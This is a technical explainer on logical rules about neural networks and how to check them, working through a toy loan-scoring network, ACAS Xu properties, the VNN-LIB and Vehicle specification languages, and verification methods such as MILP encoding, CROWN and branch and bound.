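# Logical rules for neural networks: explaining their decisions and stating the properties they should satisfy

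## What a logical rule about a neural network says, and its three uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The numbers' meanings aren't labelled, and an engineer can seldom tell from them what the network will do on an input nobody has tried. A logical rule about a network is an if-then statement that whenever the input meets one condition, the output meets another. For example, "If an applicant earns at least this much and owes no more than that, the bank approves the loan." Engineers write such rules to specify what a network must do. People who train networks use them where examples with known answers are scarce, and people who want to understand a finished network use them to describe it.

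### A network as a function

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through layers of units from input to output, with no loops. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which Albarghouthi (2021) uses throughout *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. It outputs zero when the sum is negative and otherwise leaves the sum unchanged. The whole network is one function N that takes a list of numbers x and returns a list of numbers N(x). With ReLU units, N is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and N is a linear formula inside each.

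A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example from here on. It scores loan applications on three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: income a, savings b and debt d. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, the score s:

h₁ = ReLU(2a + b − 1), h₂ = ReLU(d − b), s = h₁ − h₂

The bank approves the loan when s is at least 0.25. Higher income and savings raise h₁. h₂ is positive only when debt exceeds savings, and it lowers the score. For the applicant (a, b, d) = (1, 0.5, 0.2), h₁ = 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and h₂ = 0 because d − b is negative. The score is 1.5, so the bank approves the loan. An applicant with the same top income, no savings and the maximum debt, (1, 0, 1), has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so the score is 0 and the bank refuses the loan.

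A little algebra removes the ReLUs. The bank approves exactly when 2a + b ≥ 1.25 and 2a + 2b − d ≥ 1.25. For a network of realistic size, the same algebra would produce too many inequalities for anyone to read, so people look for shorter, less complete statements.

### The logic

A condition such as "a ≥ 0.9" is either true or false of a given applicant. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is false. Albarghouthi defines the implication "if A then B", written A ⇒ B, as shorthand for "not A, or B", so it is false only when A is true and B is false.

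Under this definition, an implication is true whenever its if-part is false. "If income is at least 2, the bank refuses the loan" is true of every applicant in the example, because no income exceeds 1. The rule is useless, though, because it never applies. An implication also doesn't guarantee its converse. If high income implies approval, nothing follows about people with low incomes.

"For all x" turns a condition on one input into a claim about every input in a stated domain. One exception refutes the claim, but testing alone can't prove it when the domain is infinite, as the cube of possible applicants is. Entailment can prove it. A entails B when every input that makes A true also makes B true, as "a ≥ 0.9" entails "a ≥ 0.5". This means no input satisfies "A and not B", so proving that no such exception exists proves the claim.

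### What counts as a rule

A rule about a network N has the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)).

The precondition P concerns only the input, and the postcondition Q concerns only the output. An input is a counterexample if it satisfies P but its output violates Q. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) gives essentially this definition and sorts rules by the conditions they contain.

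Propositional rules combine inequalities on single features using "and", "or" and "not", which makes them easy to read. For example, the precondition of "income at least 0.9 and debt at most 0.5 implies approval" is a box in the space of applicants, with sides parallel to the axes. Oblique rules allow inequalities on weighted sums, so their boundaries can slant. An example is "if 2a + b ≥ 1.25 and d ≤ b, the bank approves". This rule holds because d ≤ b switches h₂ off and 2a + b ≥ 1.25 makes h₁ at least 0.25.

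The remaining kind, the M-of-N rule, lists N conditions and requires at least M of them to hold (Wurm also allows "exactly" and "at most"). An example for the loan network is that the bank approves if at least two of "income at least 0.8", "savings at least 0.8" and "debt at most 0.2" hold. This rule is false. High income together with either of the other conditions is enough for approval, but an applicant with no income, full savings and no debt, (0, 1, 0), meets the other two conditions and scores 0.

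Every propositional rule is also an oblique rule, since a single feature is a weighted sum with one nonzero weight, and every oblique rule is a 1-of-1 rule. The advantage of the more general forms is exactness. The boundary between approval and refusal in the loan network slants, so no finite collection of boxes can match it, but the two weighted-sum inequalities above match it exactly. The drawback is that "2a + 2b − d ≥ 1.25" means little to a loan officer.

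Some rules compare two inputs. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, asks whether a bank could guarantee approval to an applicant who differs from an approved one only in having a higher income. Wurm handles such monotonicity rules by placing two copies of the network side by side, so that the comparison becomes an ordinary rule about one larger network. The loan network satisfies Darwiche's rule because more income never lowers the score. Checking is harder on larger networks. Wurm proves that checking any of these kinds of rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

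### One sentence, three uses

In February 2025, 38 researchers from logic, verification, machine learning and neighbouring fields attended Dagstuhl Seminar 25061. In *Logic and Neural Networks*, the organisers, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, name three roles for logical rules. Rules can express safety properties that a network should satisfy. They can provide "weak supervision", which adds to direct supervision in training or replaces it. And they can explain networks or their decisions. Darwiche's title refers to a different set of roles: logic as a basis for computation, learning from data together with knowledge, and reasoning about the behaviour of learned systems. Requirements and explanations both fall under the last of these.

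A single rule, such as "income at least 0.9 and debt at most 0.5 implies approval", can serve in all three of the seminar's roles.

The bank might adopt it as lending policy. It is then a requirement, and it applies to whatever network the bank deploys, including next year's replacement. A counterexample is an applicant whom the policy entitles to a loan and whom the bank turns away on the network's score. The network is at fault. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) uses the programmer's word for a network that breaks its specification, "buggy", and the remedy is to repair the network or train it again. (The bank may also come to regret the policy, but no score from the network could show that the policy was wrong.)

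The rule can also help train the network when the bank has thousands of old applications but no record of the decisions. This supervision is weak because the rule requires a score of at least 0.25 for every application that meets the precondition, but doesn't specify the exact score. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes a large class of systems in which logical constraints enter the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as a penalty for violations. If the half-trained network gives a qualifying applicant a score of 0.05, the violation means only that training is unfinished. The shortfall of 0.2 can serve as the penalty, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to shrink it.

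Training a network with a rule may also fail to make the network satisfy it. Belle and colleagues point out that training minimises a loss that combines the data with the constraints, and that a low loss does not guarantee that the constraints hold. A bank that needs the guarantee has to treat the rule as a requirement and check the trained network against it. Requirements and supervision overlap in practice, because engineers often put a safety requirement into the training loss in the hope that the finished network will meet it. *Logic and Neural Networks*, Schloss Dagstuhl's seminar announcement, lists this enforcement of requirements as a separate topic from training with scarce labels.

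The explanatory use reverses the relation between rule and network. A regulator asks how the finished network behaves, and an analyst offers the rule as part of the answer. The network is now fixed, so a counterexample shows that the explanation is false and the analyst has to revise it. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) train a decision tree to reproduce a network's predictions, read rules off the tree, and explicitly count any disagreement as a deficiency of the rules, not the network. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports that most explanations from heuristic methods, which look only at the neighbourhood of one input, are incorrect over the whole input space.

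When a rule about a network fails, the reader needs to know what its author was using it for. The wording often doesn't make this clear, and people do reuse rules for different purposes. For example, *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that infers rules from the activity of a network's inner units. The paper offers these rules both as explanations and as "likely specifications" for networks that never had any.

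### Soundness, coverage and fidelity

A rule is sound when it holds for every input in its domain. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that predict missing facts in a database. Morris and Horrocks call a rule sound if, on any dataset, the network predicts every fact the rule derives. They ask for soundness because they want rules that truly express why the model makes a prediction.

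The income-and-debt rule is sound for the loan network. The score never falls as income or savings rise, and never rises with debt, so the lowest-scoring applicant who meets the precondition is (0.9, 0, 0.5), with h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.5 and a score of 0.3. This argument relies on the domain, in which savings cannot be negative. If the bank recorded overdrafts as negative savings, the applicant (0.9, −0.1, 0.5) would score 0.1 and the rule would fail.

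Coverage is the share of inputs that meet a rule's precondition. If applicants are spread evenly over the cube, a tenth have an income of at least 0.9, and half of those have a debt of at most 0.5, so the rule covers 5% of inputs. The bank approves about 54% of all applicants, so the rule, although true, accounts for less than a tenth of the approvals. The table compares it with some other rules.

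| Rule | Sound? | Coverage | Share of covered inputs where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ≥ 0.9 and debt ≤ 0.5 ⇒ approval | Yes | 5% | 100% |
| 2a + b ≥ 1.25 and d ≤ b ⇒ approval | Yes | 35% | 100% |
| At least two of: income ≥ 0.8, savings ≥ 0.8, debt ≤ 0.2 ⇒ approval | No | 10% | 93% |
| Income ≥ 0.5 ⇒ approval | No | 50% | 84% |
| Income < 0.1 ⇒ refusal | Yes | 10% | 100% |

Writers on explanation call the last column precision. Some methods openly settle for high precision. Anchors, a popular method for explaining single decisions, looks for rules that probably exceed a chosen level of precision and picks the one with the widest coverage, as *MAnchors* (2025) explains. But high precision on a sample is weak evidence that a rule has no exceptions. The checklist rule in the table fails on only 0.7% of all applicants, so a test on 100 applicants drawn at random would find no counterexamples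 about half the time.

If a description gives an answer for every input, it could stand in for the network, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. "Approve exactly when income is at least 0.5" agrees with the loan network on about 80% of evenly spread applicants. As a rule it is false in both directions, because the network refuses (1, 0, 1) despite the top income and approves (0.3, 1, 0) despite a low one. Fidelity also does not measure whether the network is right. On Cora, a benchmark for sorting 2,708 scientific papers by topic, Cavalcante and Rocha's rules reproduce 90.7% of the test predictions of a model that is itself correct on 74.4%.

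Coverage and fidelity both depend on how often each input occurs, and real applicants are not spread evenly over a cube. Among people with incomes between 0.5 and 0.6 and savings below 0.05, the income description and the network always disagree. The 80% figure would be badly misleading for a bank with many such applicants. Soundness depends on which inputs are in the domain, not on how often each one occurs.

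Soundness also doesn't make a rule sensible. The last rule in the table is sound, and it means that someone with ample savings, no debt and no income never gets a loan. Morris and Horrocks found sound but nonsensical rules in their trained networks, even though the networks did well on test data. Such rules explain the networks correctly, and the fault is in the networks' behaviour. A check against requirements will detect that behaviour only if someone has written a requirement that excludes it.

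## Rules as requirements on a network

To check a network, someone must first write down what it must do. A bank can quickly write a lending policy based on three numbers. But nobody knows how to write a complete requirement for a network that takes photographs as input, so people check these networks against partial requirements that they can state exactly.

### Rules about one run

The most direct kind of requirement names a region of inputs and limits the output everywhere in it. Suppose the bank has a policy of turning away people with heavy debts and low incomes: "debt at least 0.9 and income at most 0.3 implies rejection". For the loan network, the policy becomes

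for all (a, b, d): d ≥ 0.9 and a ≤ 0.3 ⇒ s(a, b, d) < 0.25.

The formula has no condition on savings, so it applies even to applicants who have more in savings than they owe. Whoever wrote the policy may not have had these applicants in mind.

The best-known requirements of this kind come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the verifier of that name, reports that the developers had stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

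Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot test every point in a continuous range of distances and angles.

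*Reluplex* lists ten properties for these networks. In words, property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it is

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

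The property's numerical bounds are much more specific than its wording. "Directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. An intruder 1,400 feet away is closer and presumably more dangerous, but it falls outside the precondition, so the property doesn't restrict the network's output there. The property also doesn't apply to three of the 45 networks, which cover cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute of vertical separation left.

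A counterexample can reveal a bad requirement as well as a bad network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. *Reluplex* found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks to which the property applied, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, so they may go on recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. Property 8, which applied to a single network, also failed. In that case, the counterexample showed that the network differed from the original lookup table, and the plan was to retrain it. The verifier's output does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, so people who knew the system had to judge whether the requirement or the network was wrong.

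Where nobody can describe a suitable region in meaningful terms, people often settle for a small neighbourhood of a known input. Local robustness requires that every input near a given x₀ gets the same class as x₀:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀)).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single feature, so for an image the rule lets every pixel vary by up to ε. In the loan network, the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2) scores 1.5. The worst change of size ε lowers income and savings by ε and raises debt by ε. At ε = 0.31 this gives (0.69, 0.19, 0.51) and a score of exactly 0.25, so the approval is robust up to 0.31 but not beyond. The formula mentions N twice, but only one run varies, because x₀ is fixed and its class can be computed beforehand.

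### Rules that compare two runs

Whether a bank treats people alike depends on what it would have told somebody else, and no formula about a single application can capture that. The rule has to range over pairs of inputs, x and x′, and a counterexample is then a pair too. Individual fairness, in the form that Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give it, requires that a sensitive feature i such as sex or race makes no difference by itself:

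for all x, x′: xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j ⇒ class(N(x)) = class(N(x′)).

The loan network has no sensitive feature, so it satisfies the rule trivially. A network that took the applicant's postcode and refused everybody from certain neighbourhoods would also satisfy it. The formula forbids only the direct use of the sensitive feature, so a bank that wants more needs a different requirement.

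Monotonicity in feature i changes the comparison from "different" to "at least as large":

for all x, x′: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j ⇒ N(x) ≤ N(x′).

With income as feature i, this is the formula behind Darwiche's question whether a higher income could ever cost an applicant the loan.

Robustness also has a two-run version, in which neither input is fixed. It can't require the same class for every pair of neighbours, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. *Reluplex* therefore requires that if two inputs differ by at most δ in every feature, each output score differs by at most ε. The loan network satisfies this with ε = 5δ, since its score changes at most twice as fast as income, twice as fast as savings and as fast as debt. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming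 Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes another solution, which is to tolerate changes of class only for inputs near the boundary.

The two runs may also belong to different networks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, expresses equivalence as the requirement that two networks give the same class for every input in a set R. An engineer who proves that two networks are equivalent on R may replace a large network with a much smaller one, as long as the inputs stay in R.

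### From formula to query

Verifiers need these formulas in a file. The developers of verifiers have met in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020, and the query language of that competition, VNN-LIB, has become the de facto standard. A VNN-LIB query doesn't contain the network, which sits in a separate file in an exchange format called ONNX. The query asks for an input with certain properties, so its author has to turn the rule round. The bank's rule is that every applicant with high debt and low income is refused. The query asks for an applicant with high debt and low income who gets the loan. In version 1.0 it reads:

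```
; income, savings and debt
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.3)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.9 X2) (<= X2 1.0)))
; the bank approves
(assert (>= Y0 0.25))
```

Names starting with X are the network's inputs, and Y0 is its score. Values that make all four assertions true are a counterexample to the rule, and the rule holds if a solver proves that there are none.

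Version 1.0 handles this rule and ACAS Xu's property 3 well, but it can't express much beyond that kind of rule. A query refers to one network with one input and one output, so it cannot compare two runs, and it cannot refer to hidden units. Users who want to check monotonicity therefore merge two copies of the network into one larger ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to this workaround because the solver can no longer reuse results from one copy on the other, and because the merged file is not the one that will run in practice. Queries also grow with the size of the input. By Cordeiro and colleagues' count, the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier. And because version 1.0 had no official grammar, different solvers came to accept incompatible variants of the language.

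A query in version 2.0 first declares its networks, giving each a name and the shapes and numeric types of its inputs and outputs. It can also declare hidden layers, which the assertions can then constrain. To check monotonicity in income, the query declares the loan network, declares a second one with the note `(equal-to loan)`, and asserts that the second applicant has at least the first one's income, the same savings and debt, and a lower score. With this note, the solver uses the same weights for both runs. A similar note, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

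Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. Given the networks, a query is satisfiable exactly when some choice of inputs makes every assertion true. Without such a definition, nobody could prove that a solver answers queries correctly. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to make sure that its parts are consistent with one another. They report that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to supporting the standard.

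The numeric types matter because the same formula can be true for real numbers and false for a computer's floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in their units. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives roughly 0.93749994, so rounding breaks monotonicity. Many solvers reason about real numbers anyway because it is easier, and version 1.0 gave authors no way to specify whether that was acceptable. In version 2.0, an author who declares the type `real` explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the proof may not hold for the running program.

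### Rules in the units of the problem

Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs to a standard range before training, because networks learn better that way. A rule for the verifier then has to use the rescaled numbers rather than the ones people use. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a specification language meant to let people write rules without converting the numbers themselves.

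Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, with a gusty crosswind and an imperfect position sensor. A network reads the current and previous sensor values, x and y, and changes the car's sideways velocity by v. The aim is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. This is a statement about the car's whole journey, and no verifier for networks can take it on directly. Daggitt and colleagues derive a requirement on the controller alone:

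|x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |v + 2x − y| < 1.25.

They prove in Agda, by induction over the steps of the journey, that any controller obeying this rule keeps the car on the road. It remains to show that the network obeys it. But the network doesn't see metres. It sees u = (x + 4)/8 and w = (y + 4)/8, which run from 0 to 1 as the position runs from −4 to 4. Substituting these gives the rule that the verifier needs:

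0.09375 ≤ u ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ w ≤ 0.90625 ⇒ |v + 16u − 8w − 4| < 1.25.

An expert on cars can judge the first version if they read the logic correctly, but hardly anyone could judge the second, and an algebra mistake would make the verifier prove the wrong thing. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect the two levels the "embedding gap". In Vehicle, the user writes the rule in metres and defines the rescaling once, in a function named `normalise`. The compiler then produces the query for the verifier, along with versions for training the network and for the larger proof. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle in this way to state a rule about antibiotic doses in clinical units.

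Vehicle can also apply a rule to a dataset, so a single line can require robustness around every image in a collection. CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language, can do the same and connects to more verifiers than Vehicle. These languages make it much easier to write rules correctly, but they don't help an author who can't define the concept a rule is about.

### Concepts that nobody can define

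A self-driving car should slow down for a pedestrian. The postcondition of this rule, that the car slows down, is easy to write. But nobody can write the precondition, which would have to hold for exactly those arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian, in any clothes, posture, weather and light. Bollig makes the same point about telling dogs from cats and adds that if we could write the definition down, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. This is a deep problem for verification because people use networks mainly for tasks they can't specify.

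The usual solution is to use labelled examples in place of a definition. If people have marked a photograph as showing a pedestrian, then every image within ε of it should count as showing one too, and the requirement becomes local robustness around each example. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this "data as specification" and measures how little it covers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The largest ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, while any two images of the same digit differed by much more than that in at least one pixel. Neighbourhoods of the training images therefore contained none of the test images, so a network could pass every check and the proofs would still not apply to new digits. Larger neighbourhoods don't solve the problem, because they soon contain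 images that the network misclassifies. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), calls the method "extremely overfitted".

Xie, Kersting and Neider propose using a second network as the missing predicate. Their example is a stop sign. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a network trained only to recognise stop signs. The requirement is then

for all x: g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate.

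To a verifier, this is an ordinary rule about two networks. The same technique can restrict a rule to realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it tends to do so badly on inputs unlike its training data. A rule can therefore exempt every input that the autoencoder reproduces with a large error, so that engineers don't get counterexamples that look like random noise. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on an existing verifier, Marabou, and tested it on MNIST and German traffic signs. One rule required f to output a given class whenever g recognises that class. The prototype proved this rule for all the traffic-sign networks. On MNIST it found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

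Such a proof depends on the accuracy of g. If g fails to recognise a stop sign half covered in snow, the precondition is false for that image and the rule permits the car to drive on. If f misses the sign too, the verifier will still report success. In the traffic-sign experiment, g had fifteen hidden units and took images of 16 by 16 pixels, so the proofs show that the method runs, which was the experiment's purpose, but very little about traffic signs. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies might supply reference networks. This should make shared mistakes rarer but can't rule them out, because that would require the definition of a stop sign that was missing in the first place.

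Geng and colleagues look for the definition inside the network. A ReLU unit is on when its output is positive and off otherwise. An activation pattern lists some units that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. In the loan network, the pattern "h₁ off" guarantees refusal because the score can't be positive without h₁. The pattern "h₁ on and h₂ off" doesn't guarantee approval, because the applicant (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) follows it and scores only 0.1.

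To find a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run all the training images of that digit through the network. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern lists a unit as "on" if it is on for at least 99% of the images, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1%. The requirement is that the network assigns that digit to every input in the input space that follows the pattern. They proved that the network meets this requirement for the digit 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1, or 84%, whereas neighbourhoods of the training images covered none. At a threshold of 100%, the pattern lists fewer units and covers 1,124 of the images, but eight images of other digits also follow it. At 90%, it covers only 126. The digit 1 is the most favourable case, and at the 99% threshold the pattern for 8 covers 71% of its test images.

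This is a large gain in coverage, but it changes what is being proved. The pattern comes from the network under test, so the rule says only that the network answers 1 when its units behave as they usually do for a 1, and that answer could still be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 but is labeled 7. They attribute this to ambiguous data, and the image may well look like a 1 to people too, but the proof can't be used to distinguish an ambiguous image from a plain mistake. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) raises the more practical objection that a pattern belongs to one network and nobody can check it against knowledge of the subject. For example, a bank that retrains its network has to start again, and a loan officer can't judge whether "h₁ off" is good policy.

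That paper instead derives its requirements from reference algorithms, for networks that do jobs such as controlling internet congestion. Experts can read the resulting rules, which apply to any network that does the same job. The developers of ACAS Xu similarly had a lookup table to use as a reference. No older algorithm recognises pedestrians well enough to serve as one.

### A narrow set of properties

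Most of the attention has gone to the requirements that can be expressed in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. In the Dagstuhl seminar report by Belle and colleagues, the verification group says that the field is "overly focusing on a very specific set of properties", and doubts that those properties are useful enough to justify the work that has gone into them. The group asks for languages that non-experts can use and that can describe systems of several networks, and for new ways of finding requirements, including automatic ones. Pierre-Jean Meyer, who spoke at the same seminar about certifying AI for trains, said the two main obstacles were defining formal specifications and the amount of computation needed.

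The criticism seems fair. Local robustness is easy to state for any classifier, which makes it convenient for comparing verifiers, and a competition rewards progress on the properties its query language can express. Version 2.0 of the language can express more properties, but it doesn't make requirements about pedestrians any easier to state.

Requirements for language models are much less settled. Manino and colleagues say that work to extend verification tools to these models is well under way, and the hidden-layer declarations in VNN-LIB 2.0 let users write rules about attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that relate the words of a text to one another. The two-run formulas are the easiest to apply to language models. Individual fairness, for example, would require a model that sorts loan applications written as letters to give the same answer when only the applicant's first name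 changes. Robustness is harder to specify because a change to a sentence has no obvious size. Geng and colleagues ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same, and leave the question open.

For a model that writes text, the postcondition can be hard to define too. "The answer is a valid date" and "the answer does not contain this password" are exact conditions on a string. At Dagstuhl, Gagandeep Singh listed failures of these models that formal methods ought to address, including making things up, producing toxic replies and leaking sensitive information. But "true", "toxic" and "sensitive" have no definition in terms of characters, just as "pedestrian" has none in terms of pixels. A rule that uses these words needs another model or a person to decide when they apply, so its guarantee depends on that judge.

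## Proving or refuting that a network obeys a rule

A verifier searches for a counterexample to a rule, and proves the rule by showing that none exists. A ReLU network is linear on any region of inputs where the same units stay on, so the verifier can check a whole region at once instead of trying its infinitely many inputs one by one.

Take the bank's policy that "debt at least 0.9 and income at most 0.3 implies rejection". The loan network breaks it. For the applicant (0.3, 1, 0.9), h₁ = 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 0.6, and h₂ = 0 because savings exceed debt. The score is 0.6, so the bank approves the loan. Suppose the bank exempts such applicants by adding "savings at most 0.2" to the precondition. Now 2a + b − 1 is at most 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, which makes h₁ zero and guarantees refusal, so the new rule is sound. (Any limit on savings below 0.775 would also have worked.)

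### An exact encoding

Solvers for systems of linear inequalities are fast and mature, but a ReLU isn't linear. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 gets round this. Suppose a unit computes h = ReLU(z), and z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Call the yes-no variable δ and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The solutions are therefore exactly the pairs in which h = ReLU(z).

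In the bank's original policy, 2a + b − 1 runs from −1 to 0.6, which gives

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ 2a + b − 1, h₁ ≤ 0.6δ₁, h₁ ≤ 2a + b − 1 + (1 − δ₁).

The second unit gets four similar inequalities with its own variable δ₂. The verifier adds the limits on income and debt and the condition for approval, h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.25, and looks for a solution. Of the four cases, the two with δ₁ = 0 have no solution because the score can't be positive. The case δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0 contains the counterexample (0.3, 1, 0.9).

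Each further unit can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to avoid checking most of the cases. Reluplex delayed splitting units into cases. It adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to let ReLU equations be violated temporarily. It then repaired the violated equations one at a time, and split a unit into its two cases only when the repairs kept failing. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes some later approaches. Marabou 2.0 adds up an attempted solution's violations of the ReLU equations and reduces the total by continuous optimisation. NeuralSAT records combinations of on and off units that it has found to yield no solution, and skips every later case that contains one.

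### Bounds and splitting

Many units need no yes-no variable, because simple arithmetic shows that they are always on or off for the inputs being checked. Interval bound propagation does this arithmetic layer by layer. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the lower end for each input with a negative weight. With savings capped at 0.2, 2a + b − 1 lies between −1 and −0.2, so h₁ is off. The value of d − b lies between 0.7 and 1, so h₂ is on. The score therefore lies between −1 and −0.7, which proves the rule without case splits.

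Intervals work well on the loan network because one applicant is the worst case for both units at once. They do badly when an input pushes two units in opposite directions. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1.

The sum always equals x + (1 − x) = 1. But interval arithmetic bounds it only by [0, 2], because each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1 and the method doesn't track that the first is small whenever the second is large.

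Splitting the range tightens the bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term lies in [0, 0.5] and the second in [0.5, 1], so the sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The other half gives the same result. A verifier trying to prove f(x) ≤ 1.6 would fail on the whole range but succeed after one split. Proving f(x) ≤ 1.01 this way takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves f(x) ≤ 1.

The CROWN method keeps track of the dependence by bounding each unit with linear formulas in the original input. If z can be negative or positive, ReLU(z) lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of its graph, and above the line λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Suppose x in the example runs from −1 to 2, so that both ReLUs can switch. Interval bounds give [0, 4]. With CROWN, the upper lines add up to ⅔(x + 1) + ⅔(2 − x) = 2. With λ = 1, the lower lines add up to x + (1 − x) = 1. This gives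 [1, 2], the exact range of f. With λ = 0 the lower bound would be 0, so the choice of slope matters, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the units by gradient ascent.

Bounds on their own can prove a rule but often end in "unknown". Branch and bound turns them into a procedure that, given enough time, always reaches an answer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard version:

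1. Put the original problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute bounds. If they prove the rule there, drop the problem.
3. Otherwise choose a ReLU and put two problems back, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. If the queue is empty, the rule holds everywhere.

Once every unit in a subproblem has a fixed state, the network is linear there, so any violation that remains is a real counterexample and the rule is false. Practical tools also search for counterexamples directly by following the gradient of the output from various starting points. Ren and colleagues report search trees of between 163 and 2,535 subproblems for five image classifiers. Because bounds usually tighten steadily along a branch, they also tried fixing several units at once to skip intermediate steps that would not produce a proof. This cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

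### How hard the problem is

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). It is in co-NP if every "no" has one. "Does the network obey this rule?" is in co-NP because a counterexample is a certificate for "no". A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

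Wurm proves that checking whether a network obeys a rule is co-NP-complete. The proof requires a short certificate that the network breaks the rule, and a counterexample may not be short because its coordinates could be very long numbers. Wurm's certificate lists which ReLUs are on and which of the rule's inequalities hold. Once these are fixed, the conditions on the input are linear, and known algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether they have a solution.

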